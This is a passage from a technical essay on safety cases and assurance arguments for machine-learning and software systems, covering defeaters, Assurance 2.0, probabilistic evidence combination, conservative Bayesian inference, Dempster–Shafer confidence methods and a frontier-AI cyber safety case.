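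Safety cases encourage this bias because their authors start from the conclusion. Many use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a top-level claim, such as "the system is safe", into smaller claims and the evidence for each. Haddon-Cave has seen such diagrams several yards long and warns that their complexity gives false comfort. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) note in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that engineers sometimes draw the diagram only after making the decisions, to document them.

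Bias can also enter through the plan for collecting evidence. Early in a project, many claims have no evidence yet, and the team schedules tests and analyses to provide it. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), written by a working group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, warns that such claims can become self-fulfilling prophecies. It recommends critical review and activities broad enough to find evidence against the claims.

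Vague claims are difficult to refute. Haddon-Cave cites an example from Kelly: "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated". A reader cannot tell who looked for the hazards, who found the result acceptable, or whether "mitigated" means a new design or a warning label. In machine learning, "the training data are sufficiently diverse" has the same fault. A more useful claim would be that the data include people from at least 300 separate recordings for each of eight combinations of lighting and clothing. An auditor can check this and might find it false, although the team still has to explain why 300 recordings and those eight combinations are enough.

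Kelly also describes the "apologetic" safety case, in which developers explain away a defect because redesign would cost too much. If a pedestrian detector misses its target in fog, its developers can improve it, keep the car out of fog, or argue in the safety case that fog is rare. The argument takes the least work, and readers of a long document may mistake it for a solution.

### Arguing against the claim

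One remedy is to record doubts in the case itself. A defeater is a specific reason to think that a claim is false, that its evidence is unreliable, or that a step in the argument does not follow. Bloomfield and Rushby made defeaters central to Assurance 2.0, their method for building assurance cases. Users of the method record each defeater beside the claim it challenges, then refute it, change the design, or accept it openly as a remaining risk.

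Assurance 2.0 also restricts how authors can develop a claim. Chen and colleagues explain that authors can make a claim more concrete, replace it with an equivalent one, divide it into parts, or support it with a calculation or evidence. They add a side claim where a step needs justification.

Suppose, for example, that an AI model controls the flow of cooling water in a plant, and its engineers want to claim that it cannot make the cooling unsafe. They first restate this as the concrete claim that the water stays below 90°C whatever the model requests. They then divide that claim into two parts. The first is that a conventional circuit keeps every request between 40 and 60 litres per second, and the second is that any flow in that range keeps the water below 90°C, even when the plant produces the most heat. An inspection of the circuit supports the first part, and a thermal analysis supports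 the second. The engineers also add a side claim that the model has no other way to affect the temperature.

A maintenance engineer raises a defeater. The argument assumes that the valve delivers the requested flow, but the model reads a noisy sensor and might move the valve every second. The manufacturer has tested this type of valve for a million movements, and the model could reach that number in less than 12 days. A worn valve could break and fall shut.

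The team considers running the model for a month and counting the valve's movements. This would be weak evidence, because the sensor may become noisier with age and the next version of the model may behave differently. Instead, they decide to add a timer to the conventional circuit, so that the valve can move at most once every ten minutes. That allows 144 movements a day, or about 526,000 in ten years, and they schedule a new valve every ten years.

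The timer might create a new hazard, since the model can no longer respond quickly when the plant produces more heat. But the thermal analysis already shows that even the lowest permitted flow is enough at maximum heat. The timer or the valve could still fail for physical reasons, so the team estimates the rate of such failures and includes it as a remaining risk. They leave the defeater and its resolution in the case so that anyone who later proposes removing the timer to save energy can see why it is there.

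The argument improved because the maintenance engineer, who understood valves, had a reason and an opportunity to object. The team did not need to learn anything about the model's accuracy. If the engineer had not seen the safety case, as the Nimrod's crews did not see theirs, the original argument would have looked complete.

Assurance 2.0 aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement that the system is safe. Nobody can be certain of having reached it, because the document does not show defeaters that nobody has found. A team can, however, show that qualified people searched hard for objections and that it dealt with each one they found. Chen and colleagues report that defeaters remain difficult to manage in practice, and that the method does not yet solve confirmation bias or show how to handle the doubts that remain.

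To make the search more systematic, Chen and colleagues divide the development of a self-driving car into requirements, testing and operation, and each of these into smaller steps. For each step, authors consider six sources of trouble borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This may lead them to subjects they would otherwise have overlooked, such as the training of the people who label images. But authors can fill in every box of the template without thinking hard about any of them, so it could also produce the kind of paperwork that Haddon-Cave criticised.

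### Who should write and review the case?

Outside reviewers have less reason to want a favourable answer, but they usually know less about the system. Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces stop outsourcing their safety cases and give the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major part in writing them. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would not start by assuming the equipment was safe. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York likewise advised authors to argue that "the risks are controlled" and to state where further work is needed.

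Work brought in-house still needs independent review, because a team that knows a system well may also share its designers' blind spots. The Nimrod project had a reviewer, so appointing one is not enough. Reviewers need time to read the evidence, access to the people who use the system, and the authority to withhold approval. An organisation can test how well reviewers find errors by planting ten realistic ones in a draft. If they find only six, they have probably missed about 40% of the real errors that are equally hard to spot.

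Waymo has published the structure of its safety case, which has separate layers for the vehicle's hardware, the behaviour of the driving software and the operation of the fleet. Waymo also treats the credibility of the case as something to assess, including whether its acceptance criteria are sufficient and its evaluation methods are sound. Outsiders can use the published structure to look for topics the case omits, but they need the underlying evidence to judge whether its claims are right. Waymo's crash record gives them a partial check on those claims.

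## How are measurements and reasoning combined in one assurance argument?

Safety cases combine test results and arguments about design in different ways. Some keep the two separate, and each must support its own claim. Others express an engineer's judgement as a number and include it in the same calculation as the test results, so the answer can depend more on the judgement than on the tests.

### Two parallel lines

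In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Michael Kläs and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software research institute, split the top level of the argument into the two lines of argument that the ExamAI project proposed. One is that the developers have reduced risk as far as reasonably practicable, and the other is that the probability of a dangerous failure is below a target.

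Suppose a team adds 20,000 night images to a pedestrian detector's training data. This supports the claim that the team has done what is practicable, but not the claim that the detector meets its target, because testers still have to measure how often the remaining faults cause a miss.

Depending on the target, developers may find it harder to meet the target itself or to fulfil their duty to make practicable improvements. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a warning that protects operators from a very small risk. Even a warning that often fails to appear is better than none, so the target is easy to meet and the duty is harder to fulfil. For a detector that controls a car's brakes, the target will usually be harder to meet.

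### Adding evidence from operation

Kläs and colleagues object that the target line usually contains nothing but test results. A monitor that catches some of the model's errors lowers the risk, and use outside the intended conditions raises it, but most safety cases discuss both only in words. They propose calculating with them:

P(dangerous error) ≤ f(1 − o − d) + o(1 − e).

Here f is an upper confidence bound on the model's failure rate in testing, and o is the share of inputs that come from outside the intended conditions. The monitor detects at least a share d of the model's failures, and the car recognises a share e of the out-of-scope inputs. The formula assumes that the model fails on every out-of-scope input that the car does not recognise. (The exact first term is f(1 − o)(1 − d), which is larger by a negligible amount.)

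Their example is a component that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. It may miss at most 0.2% of signs without giving a warning, and the engineers want 99.99% confidence in this. They have 100,000 test images of stop signs. In the table, each row adds one consideration to those above it:

| Consideration | Highest value allowed for f | Misses allowed in 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
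| Test results only | 0.20% | about 150 |
| Use outside the intended conditions | 0.15% | about 105 |
| A monitor that detects some failures | 0.21% | about 160 |
| A position check that detects driving abroad | 0.25% | about 190 |
| Labelling errors | 0.15% | about 105 |

The engineers estimate o at 0.05%, because the car might cross into France or encounter redesigned signs in Germany. The monitor detected 85 of 200 missed signs, which supports a value of at least 30% for d. Driving abroad accounts for half of the out-of-scope inputs, and satellite positioning detects it 99% of the time, so e is 49.5%. One label in a thousand is wrong, and the engineers assume that each wrong label caused a miss to go uncounted.

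The estimate of o matters most. If it were 0.4% instead of 0.05%, the unrecognised out-of-scope inputs alone would use up the whole target, and no test result would be good enough. Kläs and colleagues acknowledge that statistics alone usually cannot supply this number, so they ask experts to estimate it pessimistically enough to meet the stated confidence level. At 99.99%, the estimate could be too low in only one of 10,000 cases, and no expert has a record long enough to show such accuracy.

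The monitor's 30% has a different weakness. It comes from 200 missed signs, more than any row of the table allows. A model good enough to pass would give the team fewer misses to test the monitor on, so they might have to collect extra images just for that.

As a last line of defence, Kläs and colleagues recommend installing learned detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs, but they leave these detectors out of the calculation and claim no reduction in risk for them. Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions, so nobody can say what share of it a detector would catch.

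### Safety contracts

A safety contract states what a component guarantees and under which assumptions. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* writes it as

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)),

which means that whenever the assumptions A hold for an input, the output of the model M satisfies the guarantee G. No learned model achieves this for every input. The paper therefore sets a target for how often the guarantee must hold among inputs that meet the assumptions. Because testers see only a sample, the claim also needs a confidence level.

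In *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance*, Herd and colleagues work through a contract for a network that recognises construction signs. The contract assumes that the camera works normally and the weather is within a specified range, and it guarantees that the network does not miss construction signs. Suppose the target is a recognition rate of 96%, with 95% confidence. The network recognised 500 of 510 signs, which is enough to meet that target.

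The test does not show that the assumptions will hold on the road. Engineers have to argue for that separately, for instance from the camera's specification, a heater that keeps its lens clear and a rule that switches the function off in heavy snow. They also have to consider what happens if an assumption fails. Herd and colleagues include both cases:

P(G) = P(A) · P(G if A holds) + P(not A) · P(G if A fails).

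They had no measurements for the camera, so they converted the judgement that the assumptions are "very likely true with high confidence" into a probability of 91%. They treated the function's behaviour as unknown if the assumptions failed. If the function missed every sign in that case, it would recognise about 89% of signs overall, and if it missed half of them, about 94%.

Herd and colleagues instead report an expected value of 98%, with a lower bound of just under 90%, which is the safer number to use. The 98% would be right if the network worked as well with a faulty camera as with a good one. Their method produces this figure because, when there is no information about one case, it takes its starting estimate from the other.

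In the cautious version of the calculation, the judgement about the camera limits the result. Raising the network's recall from 98% to 99.9% would increase the overall figure only from 89% to 91%. Showing that the assumptions hold 99% of the time would increase it to 97% without any change to the network.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* calls the step from evidence to the claim about real use a "leap of faith" that engineers should make as small as possible. It recommends combining measured failure rates with tests aimed at known weaknesses, safeguards during operation, and improvements to the design and training data.

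A safety argument can be hard to follow if reasons for trusting a test appear in the middle of it. In 2011, Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly and colleagues proposed moving those reasons to a separate confidence argument. A mark on the diagram of the safety argument, called an assurance claim point, refers the reader to it. In the construction-sign example, authors could put one mark between the test result and the claim it supports, and explain in the attached argument who checked the labels and why the 510 images count as independent. Another mark, on the camera assumption, could lead to the evidence about the lens heater. Herd and colleagues point out that the technique does not assign a number to the confidence, but it does let a reviewer see which links have a supporting argument.

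### Weighting errors by how often inputs occur

A test on 500 images does not show what the model would do with slightly different ones. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to include these nearby inputs. They divide the space of all inputs into small cells and calculate

P(misclassification) = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ, summed over all cells i,

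where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the model gets wrong. They make the cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer. One labelled image then supplies the answer for all its close variants, and a computer can generate and test thousands of variants without anyone labelling them.

Dong and colleagues first tried this on points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes. They divided the square into 62,500 cells for the first two datasets below and 250,000 for the third:

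| Dataset | Error rate in an ordinary test | Error rate estimated from the cells |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

They attribute the lower estimates to the robustness of the models. But they also assume that the data represent real use. If so, the ordinary test already estimates the probability they want to know, and a tenfold difference between the estimates suggests that one of the methods is wrong.

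The gap probably comes from cells that contain no data. Nobody knows the correct answer there, so Dong and colleagues treat the model's most frequent answer as correct. If the model is wrong everywhere in such a cell, the method records no errors. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which would explain why the gap is largest for that dataset.

The published upper confidence bounds may also be too low. For the main example, the bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The numbers are consistent with a calculation that added a multiple of the variance where the formula requires a multiple of the standard deviation. If that mistake was made, the correct bound is about 0.9%.

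The accompanying safety argument is more useful than these figures. Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions, such as that the dataset represents real use and that estimates for different cells are independent, and turn them into side claims that the developers must justify. They concede that independence is hard to justify. A reviewer who doubts the treatment of empty cells can find the relevant claim and ask for human labels on a sample of those cells.

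The argument also needs a target to compare the estimate with. For an underwater inspection robot, Dong and colleagues use a fault tree to trace possible accidents back to misclassified objects. They suggest basing the acceptable accident rate on the record of human divers and remote operators, but note that there may be too little data to do so.

### Arguing for the threshold

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a reusable pattern for claims that a system stays within stated thresholds. Anyone using the pattern must justify each threshold, explain how it relates to safety, and show statistically that the system meets it. If they combine several measurements, they must choose the method before seeing the results. They must also say which threshold takes priority if two conflict.

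Lee and colleagues' case study shows why the justification matters. A government office had two people score each supplier's bid, and a pilot project replaced one of them with the language model GPT-4o. Two human reviewers gave inconsistent scores in 3.0% of cases, compared with 2.8% for a person and the model. The difference of −0.2 percentage points was well within the limit of 5%.

If the limit applies to the difference, as Lee and colleagues' formula implies, a model that raised inconsistency from 3% to 8% would also have passed. Lee and colleagues did not develop an argument from norms or policy, reasoning that procurement rules already accept human reviewers. Those rules justify comparing the model with a person, but not a margin of five percentage points. Agreement between reviewers also doesn't show that their scores are right, since a person and a model could both undervalue the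 same bid.

### Starting from a belief

Judgement can have an even larger effect in conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution describing what an engineer believes about a system's failure rate before testing, and updates it with the test results. Few engineers have beliefs detailed enough to specify a whole distribution, so the conservative version asks them for only one or two statements, such as "I am 90% sure that this program has no faults". As *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains, analysts then consider every prior that fits those statements and report the worst result.

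The method comes largely from researchers at City University in London. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues called for a formal treatment of confidence in safety claims. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) showed how to combine a belief that software has no faults with evidence about how often it fails.

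Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a reactor's shutdown program has no faults, and the program then handles n test demands without failing. The engineer has said nothing about the other 10%. To find the worst case, analysts suppose that a faulty program would fail on each demand with some probability q. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

0.1 · q(1 − q)ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1 · (1 − q)ⁿ).

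The worst value of q lies between the extremes, because a program with a large q would probably have failed during the test and one with a tiny q would be unlikely to fail on the next demand. For n = 1,000, the worst value is about 1 in 1,000, and the formula gives 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, or about 4 in 100,000. A uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally plausible, gives 1/(n + 2), or about 1 in 1,000.

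The test is the same in both calculations, so the engineer's belief accounts for the whole difference. With a uniform prior, testers would need about 25,000 demands without a failure to reach the same figure. A different belief changes the result considerably:

| Belief that the program has no faults | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 900 |
| 50% | 1 in 3,600 |
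| 90% | 1 in 25,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 270,000 |

The test still contributes because, without it, a 90% belief would allow a 10% chance of failure on the first demand, as a faulty program might fail every time. But the test does little to confirm the belief, since a program that fails once in 100,000 demands has a 99% chance of passing.

In the worst case, the figure of 4 in 100,000 combines a 96% chance that the program never fails with a 4% chance that it fails about once in 1,000 demands. These possibilities would not average out across 100 power stations running the program, because either every copy has the fault or none does.

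The belief has an even greater effect on long-term predictions. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the 90% belief gives at least a 97% chance of completing another 1,000 without a failure, compared with 50% from a uniform prior. For the next million demands, the belief still gives about 90%, since a program without faults will never fail, while the uniform prior gives about 0.1%. The most pessimistic prior depends on how many future demands the prediction covers. For the next demand, the worst fault is one that causes a failure about once in 1,000 demands, but for the next million it is one that causes a failure about once in 140,000.

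*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) offers a possible explanation of how aircraft certification can work. Airbus A320s had made more than 62 million flights by then, while tests before certification might provide only about 1,000. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini argue that regulators initially need only enough confidence for the first six months, when few aircraft are in service, rather than a prediction for the fleet's whole life. Those months then provide evidence for the next six.

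With a 90% belief and 1,000 successful test flights, the chance that the next 1,000 flights have no software failure is at least 97%. If they have none, the same holds for the following 2,000 flights and, if those also have none, for the 4,000 after that. The chance of at least one failure over the aircraft's life could still be close to 10%. Proceeding in stages gives the operator a chance to find and correct a fault while the fleet is small, but it does not remove that risk.

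### What could justify a 90% belief?

A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification can support a claim about the probability that the program is perfect. The engineer still has to consider whether the proof is sound and whether the specification is right. A proof would not have prevented the Warsaw accident, because the requirements were wrong. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues restrict such claims to software simple enough to be "possibly perfect", meaning it might never fail in a specific operating environment.

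Engineers can also point to earlier programs from the same team and process. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such programs have no faults, they would need 29 earlier programs, all without faults. Few teams have written that many comparable programs. Engineers also cannot directly observe that a program has no faults, only that none has appeared so far.

Compliance with a strict development standard might be a third basis, but it does not provide a probability. Rushby and colleagues propose experiments to find out whether following standards justifies confidence that software has no faults. Until such results exist, an engineer who is 90% confident that a program has no faults because it met the standard is guessing how effective the standard is. A colleague who is 50% confident would get a failure probability seven times as high from the same test.

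None of these arguments can justify believing that a learned perception system has no faults, because testers already know that it makes mistakes. Engineers can make a weaker claim instead, for instance that the failure rate is probably below one in 10,000. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) apply conservative Bayesian inference to automated cars and find that prior knowledge could help substantially if an argument about the car's design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing.

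More driving does not always reduce this dependence on judgement. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers an automated vehicle that moves to a new operating domain. Its example starts with 80% confidence in the vehicle and adds a second judgement, set at 90%, because adverse scenarios are rarer in the new domain (9% of scenarios, compared with 14% in the old one). After 200 scenarios without a failure in the new domain, confidence is 84.4% with no record from the old domain, and 89.9% if the vehicle also handled 1,000 scenarios in the old domain without a failure. As the old-domain record grows further, confidence levels off at a value that depends on the assumed beliefs and failure rates.

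A belief that software has no faults is easier to defend for a simple safeguard around a learned model. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues explain in another paper that such claims can help engineers assess a system with two channels, where either one is enough to keep it safe. Suppose a model that controls a plant's cooling makes a dangerous request once in 1,000 times, and a small conventional program is supposed to block such requests. If engineers are 90% sure that this program has no faults, the chance that a given request is dangerous and gets through is at most

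1/1,000 × 0.1 = 1/10,000.

Engineers can multiply the two probabilities here without assuming that the channels fail on different inputs, because the calculation already allows for the worst case, in which a faulty blocking program lets through every dangerous request. But the blocking program must be simple enough to inspect or prove correct. If the team replaced it with a second learned model, they could no longer defend the 90% figure and would have to measure how often both models fail together.

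## Can confidence in a whole argument be given a number?

An engineer may be 90% sure that a blocking program has no faults, but that figure applies to only one claim about one component. A safety case can contain hundreds of claims, and whoever decides whether to release the system may want to know how likely the whole argument is to be right.

This probability is easy to confuse with the failure rate that the argument is about. Bloomfield and Rushby expect an assurance case to support a judgement of how safe the system is, for example that it fails less than once in a billion hours, and a separate judgement of how confident people can be in that assessment. Confidence of 95% means expecting to be wrong one time in 20. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use a weather forecast as an analogy. If one in 20 of a forecaster's past predictions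 of sun was wrong, people can be 95% confident when she predicts sun for tomorrow. Forecasters build such a record within months, but a safety engineer who claims one failure in a billion hours may never find out whether the claim was right.

### When the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine what happens when an argument puts the probability of a disaster very low. The chance that the argument is flawed can then matter far more than the probability it arrives at. The overall probability is

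P(failure) = P(sound) · P(failure if sound) + P(flawed) · P(failure if flawed).

Suppose an argument puts the probability of failure at 10⁻⁹ per hour. There is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and in that case the probability of failure is 10⁻³. The result is

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a better design that lowered the claim to 10⁻¹² would make no noticeable difference. To bring the second term down to 10⁻⁹, the engineers would have to reduce the chance of a flaw to one in a million.

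Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. Some people feared that this particle accelerator near Geneva might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, speaking in Oxford, put the probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose there was only a one-in-a-billion chance that the reasoning behind this figure was wrong, and only a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster if it was. The overall probability would still be 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times the physicist's figure. Ord and colleagues conclude that the collider's risks are larger than the official estimates, though they could still be very small.

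The hardest number to estimate is the probability of failure if the argument is flawed. A mistake in an argument does not make a system dangerous, just as a mistake in a proof does not make the theorem false. If the system in the first example would fail only once in 100 million hours even if its argument were flawed, the overall probability of failure would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, close to the original claim.

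Testing can help with this number. By the zero-failure bound, 300,000 hours without a failure support a limit of about 10⁻⁵ whether or not the argument is sound. That would lower the overall probability to about 10⁻⁷, but only if the test does not share the argument's flaw. If the engineers misunderstood the conditions of use, they probably tested the system in the wrong conditions too.

### How doubts accumulate

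To estimate the chance that an argument is flawed, engineers can assign a confidence to each claim and combine the results. Suppose an argument needs ten claims, and the engineers are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If the claims are not independent, the probability that at least one is false still cannot exceed the sum of the ten separate doubts, 10 × 5% = 50%. The engineers can therefore be at least 50% confident in the whole argument, however the claims depend on one another. Dependence can also raise this confidence. If all ten claims could be false only for the same reason, such as falsified test records, they would be true or false together, and confidence in the whole argument would be 95%.

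The earlier example's 1% chance of a flaw is therefore a demanding assumption. It requires about 99.9% confidence in each claim if the argument has ten independent claims, and about 99.99% if it has 100.

### Bayesian networks

Engineers can represent dependence between claims in a Bayesian network, as BMW's engineers do for physical conditions such as rain. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an example in which software has passed its tests. How much this shows depends on the test oracle, the program or person that decides whether each result is right. Developers write the software and build the oracle from the same specification, so a mistake there can affect both. The example uses these invented probabilities:

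| | If the specification is right (99% likely) | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The software is correct | 99% | 50% |
| The oracle is correct | 95% | 2% |

Incorrect software passes 5% of the time with a correct oracle and 30% of the time with a faulty one. Correct software always passes with a correct oracle and passes 50% of the time with a faulty one.

Given these numbers, incorrect software passes its tests about 14% of the time. Treating the oracle's mistakes as unrelated to the software's would give about 6.5%. The network's figure is higher because incorrect software often comes from a wrong specification, which usually produces a faulty oracle as well. Passing the tests raises confidence that the software is correct from 98.5% to 99.8%.

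Bloomfield and Rushby report 33% instead of 14%, probably because somebody entered a number wrongly. Their figure matches a calculation in which a faulty oracle passes incorrect software 86% of the time instead of 30%. The error does no harm in an example whose probabilities they describe as "plucked from the air", but in a real safety case, few readers would repeat the calculation and notice a mistake like this. Networks also need many such inputs. If a claim depends on five others, each either true or false, the analyst has to supply a probability for each of 32 combinations.

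### Dempster–Shafer theory

In a Bayesian network, analysts have to divide all their confidence between "true" and "false". Dempster–Shafer theory, which is related to the subjective logic that Herd and Burton applied to a detector's recall, lets them leave some of it uncommitted. For example, given a noisy sensor's reading of a traffic light, an analyst might assign 0.6 to "red", 0.3 to "red or yellow" and 0.1 to "any colour". Belief in red is then 0.6, but the plausibility of red is 1, because none of the evidence counts against it.

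The theory also has rules for combining evidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reproduce an example by Ayoub and colleagues, in which two pieces of evidence support the claim that a hazard is very unlikely:

| | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
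| Test results | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Combined | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |

Dempster's rule multiplies every value in the first row by every value in the second. Two "sufficient" values support the claim, and so does one "sufficient" paired with one "uncertain":

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66.

The contradictory pairs, in which one value is "sufficient" and the other "insufficient", add up to 0.19. The rule discards them and divides the remaining values by their total, 0.81, so 0.66 becomes 0.66 / 0.81 ≈ 0.815. An engineer might prefer to find out why the analysis and the tests disagree.

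### Counterexamples from NASA

NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments, and published their results in a NASA report in 2016 and a journal article in 2017. Five of the methods used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or something similar, and one used weighted averages. Most proposers had supported their method with a single example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway changed the evidence in these examples, keeping the structure and settings the same as far as possible, to see whether the answers stayed plausible.

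One of their counterexamples extends Ayoub and colleagues' argument to 21 hazards. Formal verification, a mathematical check of the software, supports the claim that the developers have eliminated each of the first 20, and its sufficiency is 0.80 every time. The last hazard has the combined evidence from the table above, with a sufficiency of 0.815. To move from separate hazards to the safety of the system, the method averages them with equal weights:

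(20 × 0.80 + 0.815) / 21 ≈ 0.801.

Graydon and Holloway then changed the evidence for the twentieth hazard to 0.05 sufficient and 0.90 insufficient. It now suggests that the hazard is still there. The average becomes

(19 × 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765.

Uncertainty stays at about 0.10. Ayoub and colleagues judge an argument by comparing its sufficiency with its uncertainty, so this argument still passes. Averaging lets good evidence about 20 hazards compensate for the remaining one, even though that evidence is irrelevant to it. A manager who saw only the final figure could therefore approve a system with an uncontrolled hazard.

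Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods. For two others, they had no worked example they could reproduce, and for the third, the original example was unsuitable. In one Bayesian network, they lowered confidence that the analysts had found all the hazards from 99.9% to 0.1%, and confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%. The method based on weighted averages rates claims from −2 to 2. Its score for a system with one poorly controlled hazard fell from 1.85 to 1.25 when Graydon and Holloway relabelled nine well-controlled hazards as a single one, although neither the system nor the evidence had changed.

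Only two of the methods had any empirical support. One was tested in an experiment with 31 students, but the researchers apparently used the same answers to set the method's parameters and to test it. The other was the subject of a survey of 21 safety experts. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but the experts had no data on its accuracy.

Graydon and Holloway concede that their counterexamples do not refute the underlying probability theories, and that a method with some implausible results could still be right in most cases. They leave it to each method's proposers to show that it is. Researchers could check whether different analysts get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. The last check would be difficult because accidents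 are rare and most safety cases are confidential.

### Seven probabilities for one AI claim

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in part of a safety case for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The case argues that a model cannot give attackers dangerous help with cyberattacks. Developers cannot test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so for these the case relies on the developer's plan to detect any new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days.

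This claim depends on three others: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within another five days, and the developer switches the model off within one more day. Each has its own evidence and a side claim that justifies relying on that evidence. A further side claim is that the three together are enough, which makes seven probabilities to estimate.

For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assigned confidence values of 60%, 90% and 80% to the evidence and similar values to the side claims, making seven in all. Multiplying the seven values gives an overall confidence of about 20%. Adding up the doubts (100% minus each value) gives more than 100%, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is zero. To reach 95% by either method, each of the seven values would have to be about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult for any of these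 claims, and the seven are a small part of the full safety case.

They acknowledge that the low figures come partly from the method. The same team and budget may serve all three stages of the response, so the claims are not independent. A more thorough argument also gets a lower figure, because every added claim brings some doubt. If the developers write down an assumption they had overlooked, the argument improves but the calculated confidence falls, since the earlier calculation treated the assumption as certain.

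Barrett and colleagues also propose obtaining the individual probabilities with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, read one another's reasoning and revise. They replace the experts with language models so that outsiders can repeat the procedure and read the reasons. A repeatable procedure can still be inaccurate. Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always gives medium confidence is perfectly repeatable. Language models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

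Rough probabilities are more useful for deciding which doubts to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues suggest considering how likely each doubt is to be justified, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve. Suppose one doubt has a 30% chance of defeating the argument and takes two days to check, while another has a 40% chance and takes two months. The team should start with the first, even if both percentages are off by ten points.

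### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Bloomfield and Rushby had themselves proposed the two calculations that Barrett and colleagues used. They no longer recommend either for general use, because the result for a whole argument is always very low and depends little on how the argument works. Their 2025 method uses a different formula for each kind of relationship between claims:

| Relationship | Calculation | Example |
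|---|---|---|
| Each claim depends on the one before | Multiply the confidences | 48% × 81% × 56% ≈ 22% |
| Independent evidence for the same claim | Multiply the doubts | 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5% |
| Claims about separate situations | Take a weighted average | 60% × 90% + 30% × 95% + 10% × 80% = 90.5% |

The first example is the plan for responding to cyberattacks, without its last side claim. Multiplying the estimates is correct there because each stage starts when the previous one has succeeded, and the estimates already take that into account.

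The second concerns a claim that software contains no unreachable code, supported by testing (95% confidence) and by automated analysis of the code (90%). Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the 99.5% by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent enough. The result is just under 90%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone, so the additional evidence has reduced confidence. Even if the two methods have all their weaknesses in common, testing still provides 95%. Allowing a 10% chance of that gives

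0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% ≈ 99%.

The weighted average also has to match the claim being made. In the example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else. The average, 90.5%, is the right confidence that the system will handle the next emergency safely, provided these percentages are the shares of emergencies of each kind. Confidence that the developers have controlled all the hazards is lower. It cannot exceed 80%, the confidence in the weakest part, and it is about 68% if the parts are independent.

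Their main answer to Graydon and Holloway is that nobody should calculate confidence until reviewers have checked the argument's logic, accepted every claim as true and dealt with the defeaters. Reviewers would reject the claim about the twentieth hazard at that stage, so nobody would calculate the misleading average. This resolves the extreme case but helps less when reviewers accept a claim with some hesitation. If they are 99% confident about 20 hazards and 70% confident about one, an equally weighted average is still 97.6%. A reader would have to look at the individual claims to notice the 70%.

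Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their confidence figures are subjective judgements. They note that before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. Words can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers understood "fair chance" in different ways.

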